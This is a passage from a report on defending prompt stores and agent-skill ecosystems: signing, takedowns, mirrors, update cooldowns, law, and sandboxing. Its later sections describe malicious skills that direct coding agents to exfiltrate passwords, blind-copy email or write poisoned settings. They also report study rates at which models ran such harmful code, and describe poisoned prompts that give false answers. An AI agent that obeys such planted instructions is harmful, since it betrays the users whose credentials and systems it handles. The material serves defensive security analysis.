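AIR also says that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. A working pin would protect people who had installed one of those skills before the takeover, but not those who installed it later and pinned the new owner's version.

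### Signing schemes for skills and models

Many of the tools for signing prompts already exist. Authors who keep skills in a GitHub repository can sign every change with Git, and GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature. Sigstore can sign any file, including a SKILL.md. A prompt store would have to add a rule about which signatures it accepts and an installer that checks them. It isn't clear how many skill authors sign their work or how many users would notice a missing signature.

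If ClawHub extended trusted publishing from plugins to skills, authors would no longer need a stored token that an attacker could steal, and each version would be linked to a repository and a commit. This would not protect users if the attacker controlled the repository, as the `keyv` case showed.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It can sign a model's whole folder, including the chat template if that is stored there, so a user could detect whether someone had altered the template after the original publisher signed the model. But many people download modified copies of models from other accounts, and whoever altered the template could sign the copy under their own name.

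Skills may soon be easier to sign because they are getting a common package format. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification for packaging skills and MCP server settings in one folder. A signature has to cover a definite set of files, and a shared format would let stores agree on which files to include.

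*Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the new format alongside a study that Yang and colleagues released a day earlier. They tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. Signing those files would have identified their publishers without changing the instructions the agents read.

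## Can a store withdraw a prompt after people have copied it?

A correctly signed prompt can still turn out to be malicious, and the store then has to withdraw it. Removing the listing protects people who haven't downloaded the prompt yet, but does little for those who have. Package registries have partial ways to warn people who already installed a bad package, but these depend on names and version numbers, which a copied prompt easily loses.

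### What a registry does after a report

When somebody reports a malicious package, the response can have up to five steps:

1. Quarantine. PyPI's administrators hide the project from the index that installers read. Its owner can't change it in the meantime.
2. Removal. If the report is correct, the registry deletes the package.
3. Blocking the name. PyPI often bars anyone from registering the name again, while npm publishes an empty placeholder under it.
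4. Advisory. A public database gives the case an identifier and lists the affected versions. The malicious LiteLLM releases, for example, are PYSEC-2026-2.
5. Matching. Tools such as `npm audit` compare the advisories with a project's lock file and warn the developer if a listed version is there.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and later cleared only one, whose owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising some code and fixed this when asked. The main drawback was that quarantine applied to a whole project, so one bad release of a popular library would have made every earlier version unavailable as well.

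A placeholder on npm is a very small package. The one for `npm-cli-docs` has a notice saying that npm's security team removed malicious code and published the placeholder to protect users in future. Blocking old names has become more important because language models keep recommending them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that models still suggested at least 23 package names that had once been used for malware, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. All 13 npm names had placeholders. Without a placeholder, an attacker could register the name again and wait for a model to recommend it to users.

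Registries often respond within hours. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, handling 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The most complex cases took up to four days. Its account of the March 2026 attacks breaks down the time further:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
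| `telnyx` | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Thirteen users reported LiteLLM. For `telnyx`, PyPI relied on an automatic system that quarantines a project once enough trusted people have reported it. The system took longer than the administrators had with LiteLLM, perhaps because it had to wait for another report, but it can work when no administrator is awake.

The 2025 figures start from the report, so they leave out the time before anyone notices the malware. For the MALFEX packages on npm, that period was up to three years.

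### Removed packages that stay on mirrors

Many developers download packages from mirrors, which copy a registry's files to servers nearer to them. According to *IntelliRadar* (2024), PyPI did not formally notify its mirrors when it removed a malicious package.

*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo et al., 2023) looked for 2,035 malicious packages on 14 mirrors and found 1,661 of them (82%) on Tsinghua University's mirror. One cause was that Bandersnatch, a common mirroring program, could copy new packages without copying deletions. In May 2024, *IntelliRadar* found 781 malicious packages on the same mirror but only nine on Beijing Foreign Studies University's, where the 2023 study had found 1,638. The two studies searched for different packages, but a drop that large suggests that somebody had cleaned up the second mirror.

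Guo and colleagues also examined download records for 861 malicious packages. For 72% of them, the time from discovery to the last download was longer than the time the package had gone undiscovered. A single download by a researcher could extend this measure by months. Researchers do use mirrors to look for packages that registries have already removed. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) describes one such search of 23 mirrors.

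PyPI now marks quarantined projects in its index in a form that mirrors and installers can read, but a mirror's operator still has to act on the mark.

### Waiting before an update

Since registries usually catch attacks on popular packages within hours, a developer can avoid most of them by waiting. Many tools can now refuse any version younger than a set number of days, which developers call a cooldown. William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, examined ten prominent attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week before somebody caught them. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, lists the tools that offer a waiting period. Their defaults differ a good deal:

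| Tool | Default wait | Exceptions and limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | None | Users can set a number of days | JFrog |
| pnpm 11, another installer for npm packages | One day | May still install a newer version | pnpm |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service | Three days | Security fixes go through at once | GitHub |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days | Users can't change it | Nesbitt |
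| VS Code extensions | Two hours | Automatic updates only; some publishers exempt | Nesbitt |

Yarn, Bun, pip, uv and Bundler, which install packages for JavaScript, Python or Ruby, also have such a setting.

The default matters because few people change it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the cooldown option, only 135 (9%) had turned it on, most often with a wait of seven days. Another project tried to set a four-day wait but wrote `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so the setting had no effect. In July, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for everyone who didn't choose otherwise.

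npm's own setting is still off until the user sets it, according to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*. pnpm turned on a one-day wait with version 11, but a copy of its release notes, *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, describes a "loose" mode that applies by default. If pnpm settles on a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway. A user who wants a firm rule has to ask for strict mode.

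GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says three days is long enough to outlast most short-lived attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. VS Code's two-hour wait would have been too short for the LiteLLM attack, in which the malicious code stayed available for two and a half hours. GitHub warns that a wait does little against a dormant backdoor, a maintainer who sabotages a project or a compromised build system. The warning about build systems seems too pessimistic, since an outsider spotted the malicious TanStack releases within about 20 minutes even though they came from the project's own build system. Whether a wait helps depends on how quickly someone notices the attack, however the attacker got in.

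Datadog adds that patient attackers may outlast the delay. Someone therefore has to find the problem during the waiting period, which has led to an argument about fairness. Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first. Woodruff replied that they depend mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. Brockmeier (2026) reports both sides in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. The LiteLLM case partly supports Paterson, because the 13 reports came from worried users after many people had already downloaded the malicious versions.

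Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds every new release for a while. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the maintainers would get a notice that might alert them if they hadn't made it. Woodruff agreed that this would be better but doubted that people would give up instant publishing. A queue would also need a way for urgent security fixes to skip the wait, and as some of Brockmeier's readers pointed out, a malicious maintainer could use that too.

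A prompt store could offer either kind of delay, but a few days might achieve much less there. The malicious guide in the Paperclip clones went unnoticed for three weeks, so even Snyk's 21-day wait would have ended at about the time Zenity found it. If a skill only slants its advice, perhaps nobody will report it.

Measuring a prompt's age is also harder. Nesbitt notes that for GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. Skills installed from Git repositories have the same weakness, and authors can put any date on a commit. A store would have to count from the date it first recorded each version. Even then, AIR's skill would have passed, because the change was on a linked web page, not in the skill itself.

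### How well skill stores respond

Skill stores remove malicious entries when researchers report them. They removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported, and the Paperclip clones within 12 hours.

ClawHub has not always removed malicious skills promptly. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their audit of the store on February 5, 2026, at least eight of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available there. Two of the eight did nothing directly harmful, which might explain some hesitation to remove them, but others followed patterns that OpenSourceMalware or Snyk had already made public. ClawHub also left `omnicogg` available until Unit 42 reported it, about two months after JFrog had.

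Attackers can also come back faster than a store removes them. On February 2, a researcher at Snyk identified a malicious skill named `clawhub`, which had 7,743 downloads. It was gone from the store the next day, but later that day a colleague found the attacker's new version, `clawdhub1`, which was still active when Snyk published its warning on February 4. Blocking the old name, as npm does, would not have stopped the new version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues linked one party to more than 40 skills built on the same pattern, so a store has to look for the pattern and the people behind it.

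No prompt store seems to regularly publish response times, as PyPI does. Researchers chose to write about these cases, so they can't show how long a store typically takes to respond to a report.

### Where the copies are

How much a removal achieves depends on what the store delivered in the first place:

| Kind of store | What removal stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Text to copy, such as PromptBase | New copies from the store | Every copy that a user has pasted elsewhere |
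| Hub that applications read from, such as LangSmith's | Later requests for the prompt | Copies in developers' own code or in memory |
| Index of GitHub repositories, such as skillsmp.com | Searches that lead to the skill | The author's repository, forks and installed copies |
| Registry that hosts skills, such as ClawHub | Downloads from the registry | Installed copies and copies on other sites |
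| Hosted assistants, such as custom GPTs | All further use | Replies users already have, and the author's own text |

The two stores mainly index files on GitHub, so even after Liu and colleagues' 157 skills were removed from the stores, anybody with a repository's address could still install its skill unless the author or GitHub also took the files down. Deleting a public repository also leaves its forks in place. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found four further malicious skills that ClawHub could not remove because they were in a single GitHub repository and not on ClawHub.

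A copied prompt may not show where it came from. In the example from Li and colleagues, the required header of a SKILL.md file contains only a name and a description. Someone who copies the folder to another repository doesn't have to record the version number, the original author or the store. A prompt pasted into a chatbot's settings has no header at all. If the store later announces that version 3 was malicious, the person who pasted the prompt may have no way to tell whether they have that version.

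An installed skill also keeps working after its listing disappears. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill ran real ransomware. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Removing the skill from a store would not have withdrawn that approval.

To withdraw installed copies, a store would need a program on the user's computer that regularly checks for withdrawals. ClawHub already has some of the parts. The ClawHub client could check its lock file against the registry's moderation records whenever the agent starts, then disable anything the registry has withdrawn. This would help people who installed through the client, but not those who copied the folder by hand.

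Some skills already update themselves. Moltbook, a social network for agents, distributes one that checks for a new version every few hours and downloads the latest instructions, so its operator could replace a harmful version within hours. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the operator, or presumably anyone who broke into the site, could also use these updates to hijack the agents of Moltbook's 1.5 million users. They recommend that authors make skills self-contained and leave updates to the store.

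Hosted assistants avoid most of this because the user never has a copy. OpenAI ended ChatGPT plugins, an early way to connect the chatbot to outside services, by stopping new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024, and shutting the system down on April 9. Users didn't have to uninstall anything. OpenAI can switch off a single custom GPT in the same way, although its author can paste the instructions into a new one or use them on another company's service.

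### Recognizing a prompt after someone rewords it

Advisories work for packages because a name and a version number identify the same files for everyone. GitHub added more than 6,500 npm malware advisories to its database in the year to May 2026, and a program can check a lock file against all of them.

Malicious prompts and skills don't seem to have an equivalent. The flaw in LangChain's client has a CVE number, and a malicious npm package that a skill installs can have its own advisory, but these identify the software, not the instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gave web addresses for the eight skills that were still available. An address helps the store find and remove the entry, but it doesn't help a user check a copy on their own computer.

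A database could list a hash of each malicious text, which would identify exact copies wherever they were. But changing a single comma produces a different hash. Suppose a malicious skill contains this sentence:

*Use the newest documentation and treat it as authoritative.*

An attacker who changes "newest" to "latest" has already escaped the hash. A more tolerant method compares short runs of words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of three-word sequences in two texts, their similarity is:

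similarity = (sequences in both *A* and *B*) / (sequences in either *A* or *B*)

The original sentence has seven three-word sequences, and changing one word leaves four of them intact. The two versions have ten different sequences between them, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4, and a scanner could detect the resemblance. If the attacker instead writes "Consult the latest docs and take them as authoritative," the meaning is the same, but the new sentence shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the similarity is zero.

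A language model could recognize that the two sentences mean the same thing. But it would also flag legitimate skills that point agents to current documentation, which would bring back the false alarms that make scanning difficult.

Rewording a prompt doesn't necessarily weaken the attack, either. Pham and Le's poisoned prompts for DeepSeek-7B worked almost as well after another model cleaned them up.

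Advisories could still help with ordinary malware, because an attacker who rewrites the instructions often keeps the same server. An advisory listing the address behind OpenSourceMalware's 386 skills would have matched all of them, even if their names and wording differed. A skill that tilts recommendations toward a brand may contain no such address, so this kind of matching could miss it.

### What EU law requires

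The European Union's Digital Services Act covers online services that store content for their users, including services based elsewhere but offered in the EU. These hosts must provide an electronic way to report illegal content. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows that content is illegal and doesn't act quickly to remove or block it, though the Act sets no deadline in hours.

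A report normally has to give the exact web address of the content, and the Act rules out any general duty for hosts to monitor what they store. So a store that receives a report about one skill has no general duty to search for reworded copies.

Unlike a skill that steals passwords, which is clearly illegal, a prompt that gives bad advice is usually legal, so the Act doesn't require the store to remove it. The store's own rules may still require removal. Hidden advertising can break EU consumer law, but somebody would first have to show that a business was behind the slanted advice.

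Marketplaces where traders sell to consumers must also collect each trader's name, contact details, identification and payment details before the trader can sell. If they learn that a trader has sold something illegal, they must inform everyone who bought it as a consumer in the previous six months and whose contact details they have. This is the closest the Act comes to a recall, and it would suit a shop that sells prompts. But the marketplace rules exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million, which could include many prompt shops. It is also uncertain how the rules apply to free downloads.

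The legal status of indexes is also unclear. The Act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request, but a store like skillsmp.com collects skills from GitHub whether or not their authors ask. A court might treat it more like a search engine, and the Act doesn't fully settle what search engines are liable for. GitHub, which stores the files, is plainly a host.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. They must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

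Someone who writes a malicious skill is unlikely to report it, so these reporting duties will rarely catch them. The duties are more useful when an attacker hijacks a genuine product, for example by adding malware to a skill that a company supplies with its commercial agent. The Act mostly excludes free software that isn't supplied as part of a business, and according to its introductory text, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. A store that charges for skills might have more duties than one that only hosts them.

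The Act defines software as computer code, and whether a prompt qualifies is also unsettled. A skill with a script clearly contains code, but a SKILL.md file with only English sentences may not, even if an agent following them would delete the same files as the script.

### US law and voluntary standards

US federal law has no general notice-and-removal system for malicious prompts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a store can take down a suspicious prompt with little legal risk. Anyone who uploads malware can still face prosecution under computer crime law, and Section 230 does not protect stores from federal criminal charges.

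A store faces more legal risk when it makes its own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include advertising security checks that the store doesn't carry out. Courts disagree about how far Section 230 covers a service's own recommendations, and a "clean" label from a store's scanner could raise a similar question. The INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify their high-volume sellers, but it covers physical goods, so it probably doesn't apply to prompts.

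The Open Source Security Foundation's *Principles for Package Repository Security*, which a working group prepared with CISA in 2024, goes further than the law on withdrawal. It sets out security levels that registries can work toward, and recommends that they give users a way to report suspicious packages and that they publish machine-readable advisories about malicious ones. A prompt store could adopt the reporting channel unchanged. To publish advisories, it would first need to give each prompt and version a lasting identifier that stays with the text when people install it.

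Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that skill stores scan every submission and hold any with critical findings until a person has reviewed it. They expect this to stop a large class of today's malicious skills before anyone can install them, so the store would have fewer copies to track down later.

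## What can limit the damage when vetting fails?

A store can't reliably recall a prompt that people have copied, so the last protection has to be a limit on what a package or prompt can do on the user's computer. npm introduced such a limit in July 2026, when version 12 of its client stopped running install scripts by default.

### What npm 12 blocks

Attackers like install scripts, GitHub explains, because they can steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for an application to run the package's code. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists three things that npm used to do automatically and now does only with the developer's permission:

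1. Run a dependency's install scripts. The block also covers packages that need compiling, which npm used to build even if they had no script of their own.
2. Fetch a dependency from a Git repository. A settings file in such a dependency could make npm run another program in place of Git, even with scripts turned off.
3. Fetch a dependency from a web address outside the registry.

The second rule would have refused the dependency in TanStack's malicious releases that pointed to the attacker's fork.

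Developers can approve the scripts they trust, and npm saves their approvals in the project's `package.json` file. Only dependencies' scripts need approval, so a project's own scripts still run, as Robert notes.

The change also stops scripts that legitimate packages depend on. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* cites `bcrypt` and `sqlite3`, which use them to compile code for the user's type of computer, and Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser, which uses one to download Chromium. OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* calls the new default the most important change npm could make, but warns that it will break a lot of software and helps only if people leave it on.

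Figures from the software company Databricks suggest that install scripts were a good target for npm. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports on Databricks' analysis of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked packages made up 7% of them but had over 99% of the recorded downloads. Attackers added or changed install scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, compared with 4% of the packages they created themselves. But most of that period came before npm version 12, when attackers had no reason to avoid install scripts.

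Some attackers could already run malware without an install script, as the AsyncAPI attack showed about a week after npm 12 was released. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware launched a hidden process and downloaded a larger program that gave the attacker remote control. That program could also steal credentials and spread to other packages, but the attacker had left those features switched off.

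In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) described another package that used no install scripts and had recorded millions of downloads. An older npm notice, *Package install scripts vulnerability*, had warned that a malicious package could still do harm once somebody used it. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* makes the same point about the new version, noting that a package manager can't control what code does inside a running application.

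### Stopping a skill that reads passwords

Installing a skill only copies a folder, so there is usually nothing to block at that stage. Anthropic describes the skills that come with its coding agent, Claude Code, as detailed instructions that Claude carries out with its own tools. Any limit therefore has to apply while the agent is working, a stage that npm 12 does not restrict.

*Install script allowlists* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes two main ways that package managers limit install-time code. npm, pnpm and Bun ask for approval for each package. Others, such as Nix and Swift Package Manager, run all install-time code but restrict what it can access. An agent can use both methods.

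Suppose a skill for formatting invoices also tells the agent to read the user's cloud passwords and upload them to a "diagnostics" site. The user has four possible defenses:

1. The user can limit the agent's tools, so that it may read the invoice folder and write a spreadsheet but do nothing else.
2. The agent can work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains the invoices but not the password file, and from which it can contact only a few approved sites.
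3. If the agent has to log in to an accounting service, it can have its own credentials, which expire soon and don't allow payments. A thief who got them would gain little.
4. The product can ask the user before the agent opens a file outside the invoice folder or sends anything.

The first three measures work even if nobody suspects the skill, and an attacker can't get around them by rewording the instructions. For example, if the password file isn't in the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, whatever the model does.

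Permissions are harder to set when the harmful action resembles the skill's real job. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that blind-copied messages to an attacker. The skill needed permission to send mail, so a rule that allowed sending would not have stopped it, though a rule limiting recipients might have.

### What a skill can declare and what products enforce

The header of a SKILL.md file can include an `allowed-tools` field. The format's *Specification* describes this field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", not as a limit, despite what the name suggests. It also calls the field experimental and says that support may vary between agents. Willison (2025) found the whole specification "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as an example.

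According to *Lesson 03*, a tutorial on Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking while the skill runs, but other tools still trigger a permission request. Leaving a tool off the list therefore doesn't forbid it. The skill's author writes this list, whereas with npm 12 the developer who installs a package decides which scripts to approve. An attacker could use the list to avoid permission requests that might have exposed the attack.

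The limits that count are those the agent product enforces. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested four coding agents in early 2026 and reported a weakness in each:

| Product | Main protection | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission review and limits on file paths | No separate permission request before following a skill's content |
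| Codex | Sandbox that limits where it can write | In fully automatic mode, wrote harmful settings inside the permitted folder |
| Gemini CLI | Filter for unsafe content | Trusted the project folder automatically when running without a user |
| OpenHands | The model's own refusals | Didn't mark text from a repository as untrusted |

The Codex case shows a limit of sandboxes. The agent stayed within its permitted folder, but the files it wrote could redirect later package downloads to an attacker's server. Their location did not distinguish them from ordinary settings files.

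When the Gemini CLI agent ran on a build server, settings in the project folder could pre-approve shell commands, so a stranger could write a repository with settings that approved its own commands.

The vendors confirmed all four reports, and two led to fixes. OpenHands added a warning to the model's instructions that repository text is untrusted. The three attacks that had worked before this change all failed after it, but three is a small sample, and a warning protects the user only if the model follows it.

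### The same skills on different models

These tests were part of PoisonedSkills, a larger study of what agents do after they load a malicious skill. Qu and colleagues wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand the set to 1,070. They put the harmful parts in code examples and settings that an agent might copy during an ordinary task. They tested every skill on eight combinations of product and model and recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code, or both wrote and ran it.

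| Product | Model | Ran harmful code | Wrote or ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
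| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

The percentages count technical errors as failed attacks, which makes two of the combinations look much safer than they were. MiniMax on OpenHands ran the harmful code in 72% of the 380 tests that finished. GPT-5.4 on Codex ran it in about 10% of its finished tests.

GLM-4.7 ran harmful code in 27.1% of tests on OpenHands but only 2.4% on Claude Code. Qu and colleagues conclude that a product's guardrails matter a lot for weakly aligned models, which are less likely to refuse harmful requests, but hardly at all for strongly aligned ones such as Sonnet 4.6. GLM's results are consistent with the claim about weakly aligned models, although MiniMax still ran 13.3% of the skills on Claude Code.

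The second half is doubtful, because Sonnet's rate also fell, from 10.7% to 2.3%. Qu and colleagues base it on Sonnet refusing only five skills on Claude Code that it ran on OpenHands. But Sonnet ran 115 skills on OpenHands. On Claude Code, it refused five of these, ran at most 25 and hit errors on at most seven. For the remaining skills, at least 78, Sonnet must have written the harmful code on Claude Code and stopped before running it, which is what guardrails are supposed to achieve. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that guardrails caused the drop for either model.

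The models were also vulnerable to different skills. On Claude Code, Sonnet ran harmful code from 25 skills and GLM from 26, but 11 of Sonnet's and 14 of GLM's ran on neither of the other two models. One skill for processing PDFs set up a Python environment with harmful settings. Sonnet treated the setup as routine and explained how to use the environment, while GLM identified the settings as unrelated to PDFs and asked for clarification. Only 1.6% of the skills got all three models on Claude Code to write or run the harmful code, and one skill's harmful code ran on all three.

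A verdict on a skill holds only for the model and setup used in the test. If a store tests a skill with Sonnet on Claude Code and finds nothing wrong, that is little evidence that the skill is safe with GLM on OpenHands. Testing every combination would be impractical, since several dozen products can load the same skill and most let users change models. But the store could publish the model, product and permissions it used, so that users with a different setup would know the result might not apply to them.

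Qu and colleagues suggest using several models as a barrier against malicious skills. If a store had tried the study's skills on all three models and rejected any that at least one model refused, very few would have passed. But every skill in the study was malicious, so the results don't show how many harmless skills the same rule would reject. Attackers could also start designing skills to fool all three models.

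Vetting would have caught most of these skills before any agent loaded them. A scanner that only read the files missed 99 of the 1,070, and 27 of those also got past a model. Newer models may refuse more of them, but the attacks would probably change too.

### When the harm is in the answer

Suppose a student gets a history tutor prompt from a public store, and it works well except that it makes the model give a false answer about one treaty. The chatbot has no tools, so it can't open files or contact outside servers, and there are no permissions left to restrict. The harm occurs when the student believes the answer. Asking her to approve it first would be pointless, since she asked the question because she didn't know the answer.

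Only testing or checking the answers can help. A store that tests for conditional poisoning before listing a prompt has to guess which question triggers the poisoning. A check during use doesn't have to guess, because the student supplies the question. The application could send that question to the same model without the tutor's prompt and compare the two answers. This might well expose Pham and Le's poisoned prompts, since they chose questions that the models had answered correctly with an ordinary prompt.

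The check would roughly double the cost of each answer, and most of its warnings would be false. If one question in 10,000 triggered the poisoning and the two answers disagreed on 5% of the others, the student would see about 500 false warnings for each real one. That might be tolerable if each warning only meant looking something up in a textbook, but in an automated customer-service system, somebody would have to deal with all 500.

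Comparing single answers would work less well for detecting slanted recommendations. The shopping agent in the SkillShift experiment sometimes chose Li-Ning even with the original skill, so one recommendation for the brand doesn't show that the skill was altered.

An answer can also lead to a harmful action later. In 11.1% of the PoisonedSkills tests on Claude Code, Sonnet wrote harmful code but didn't run it. The developer might still run that code outside the agent's restrictions. A sandbox around the agent would not have protected ClawHavoc's victims either, because they installed the fake prerequisites themselves.

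### What the limits cost

Every request for approval takes some of the user's attention. Checkmarx, a software security company, raises the problem of "approval fatigue" with npm 12, in which developers get so many requests that they stop reading them carefully. The problem may be worse with agents, because they can ask repeatedly during a single task. According to *Lesson 03*, a skill that stops for five permission requests is no better than typing the commands by hand. It recommends pre-approving the tools, but this also removes the protection that the requests provide.

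Approval makes more sense for rare and serious steps, such as sending money or publishing a package. The rest can be left to isolation, which doesn't interrupt anyone but can make an agent less useful. Skills that fetch content from outside sources, for example, may fail without a network connection. An agent that sorts email needs access to the mailbox, which may contain the information an attacker wants.

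These limits also move work from the store to the user. npm 12 makes developers decide which scripts to trust in each project, much as LangChain's client makes them opt in to public prompts. This makes sense because the store's operators don't know which passwords are on a user's computer or which model the agent runs on, but they usually know more about the skill than the user does.

A store could require authors to list the files, tools and sites that a skill needs, then test the skill with access to nothing else. The user's agent could also block the skill from using anything not on the list. `allowed-tools` can't do this now because it grants permission but doesn't restrict anything.

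Agent makers would also have to enforce the limit by default, since few users are likely to set it up themselves, just as few projects turned on Dependabot's waiting period. pnpm began blocking dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, according to Robert, and npm took another 18 months to do the same.
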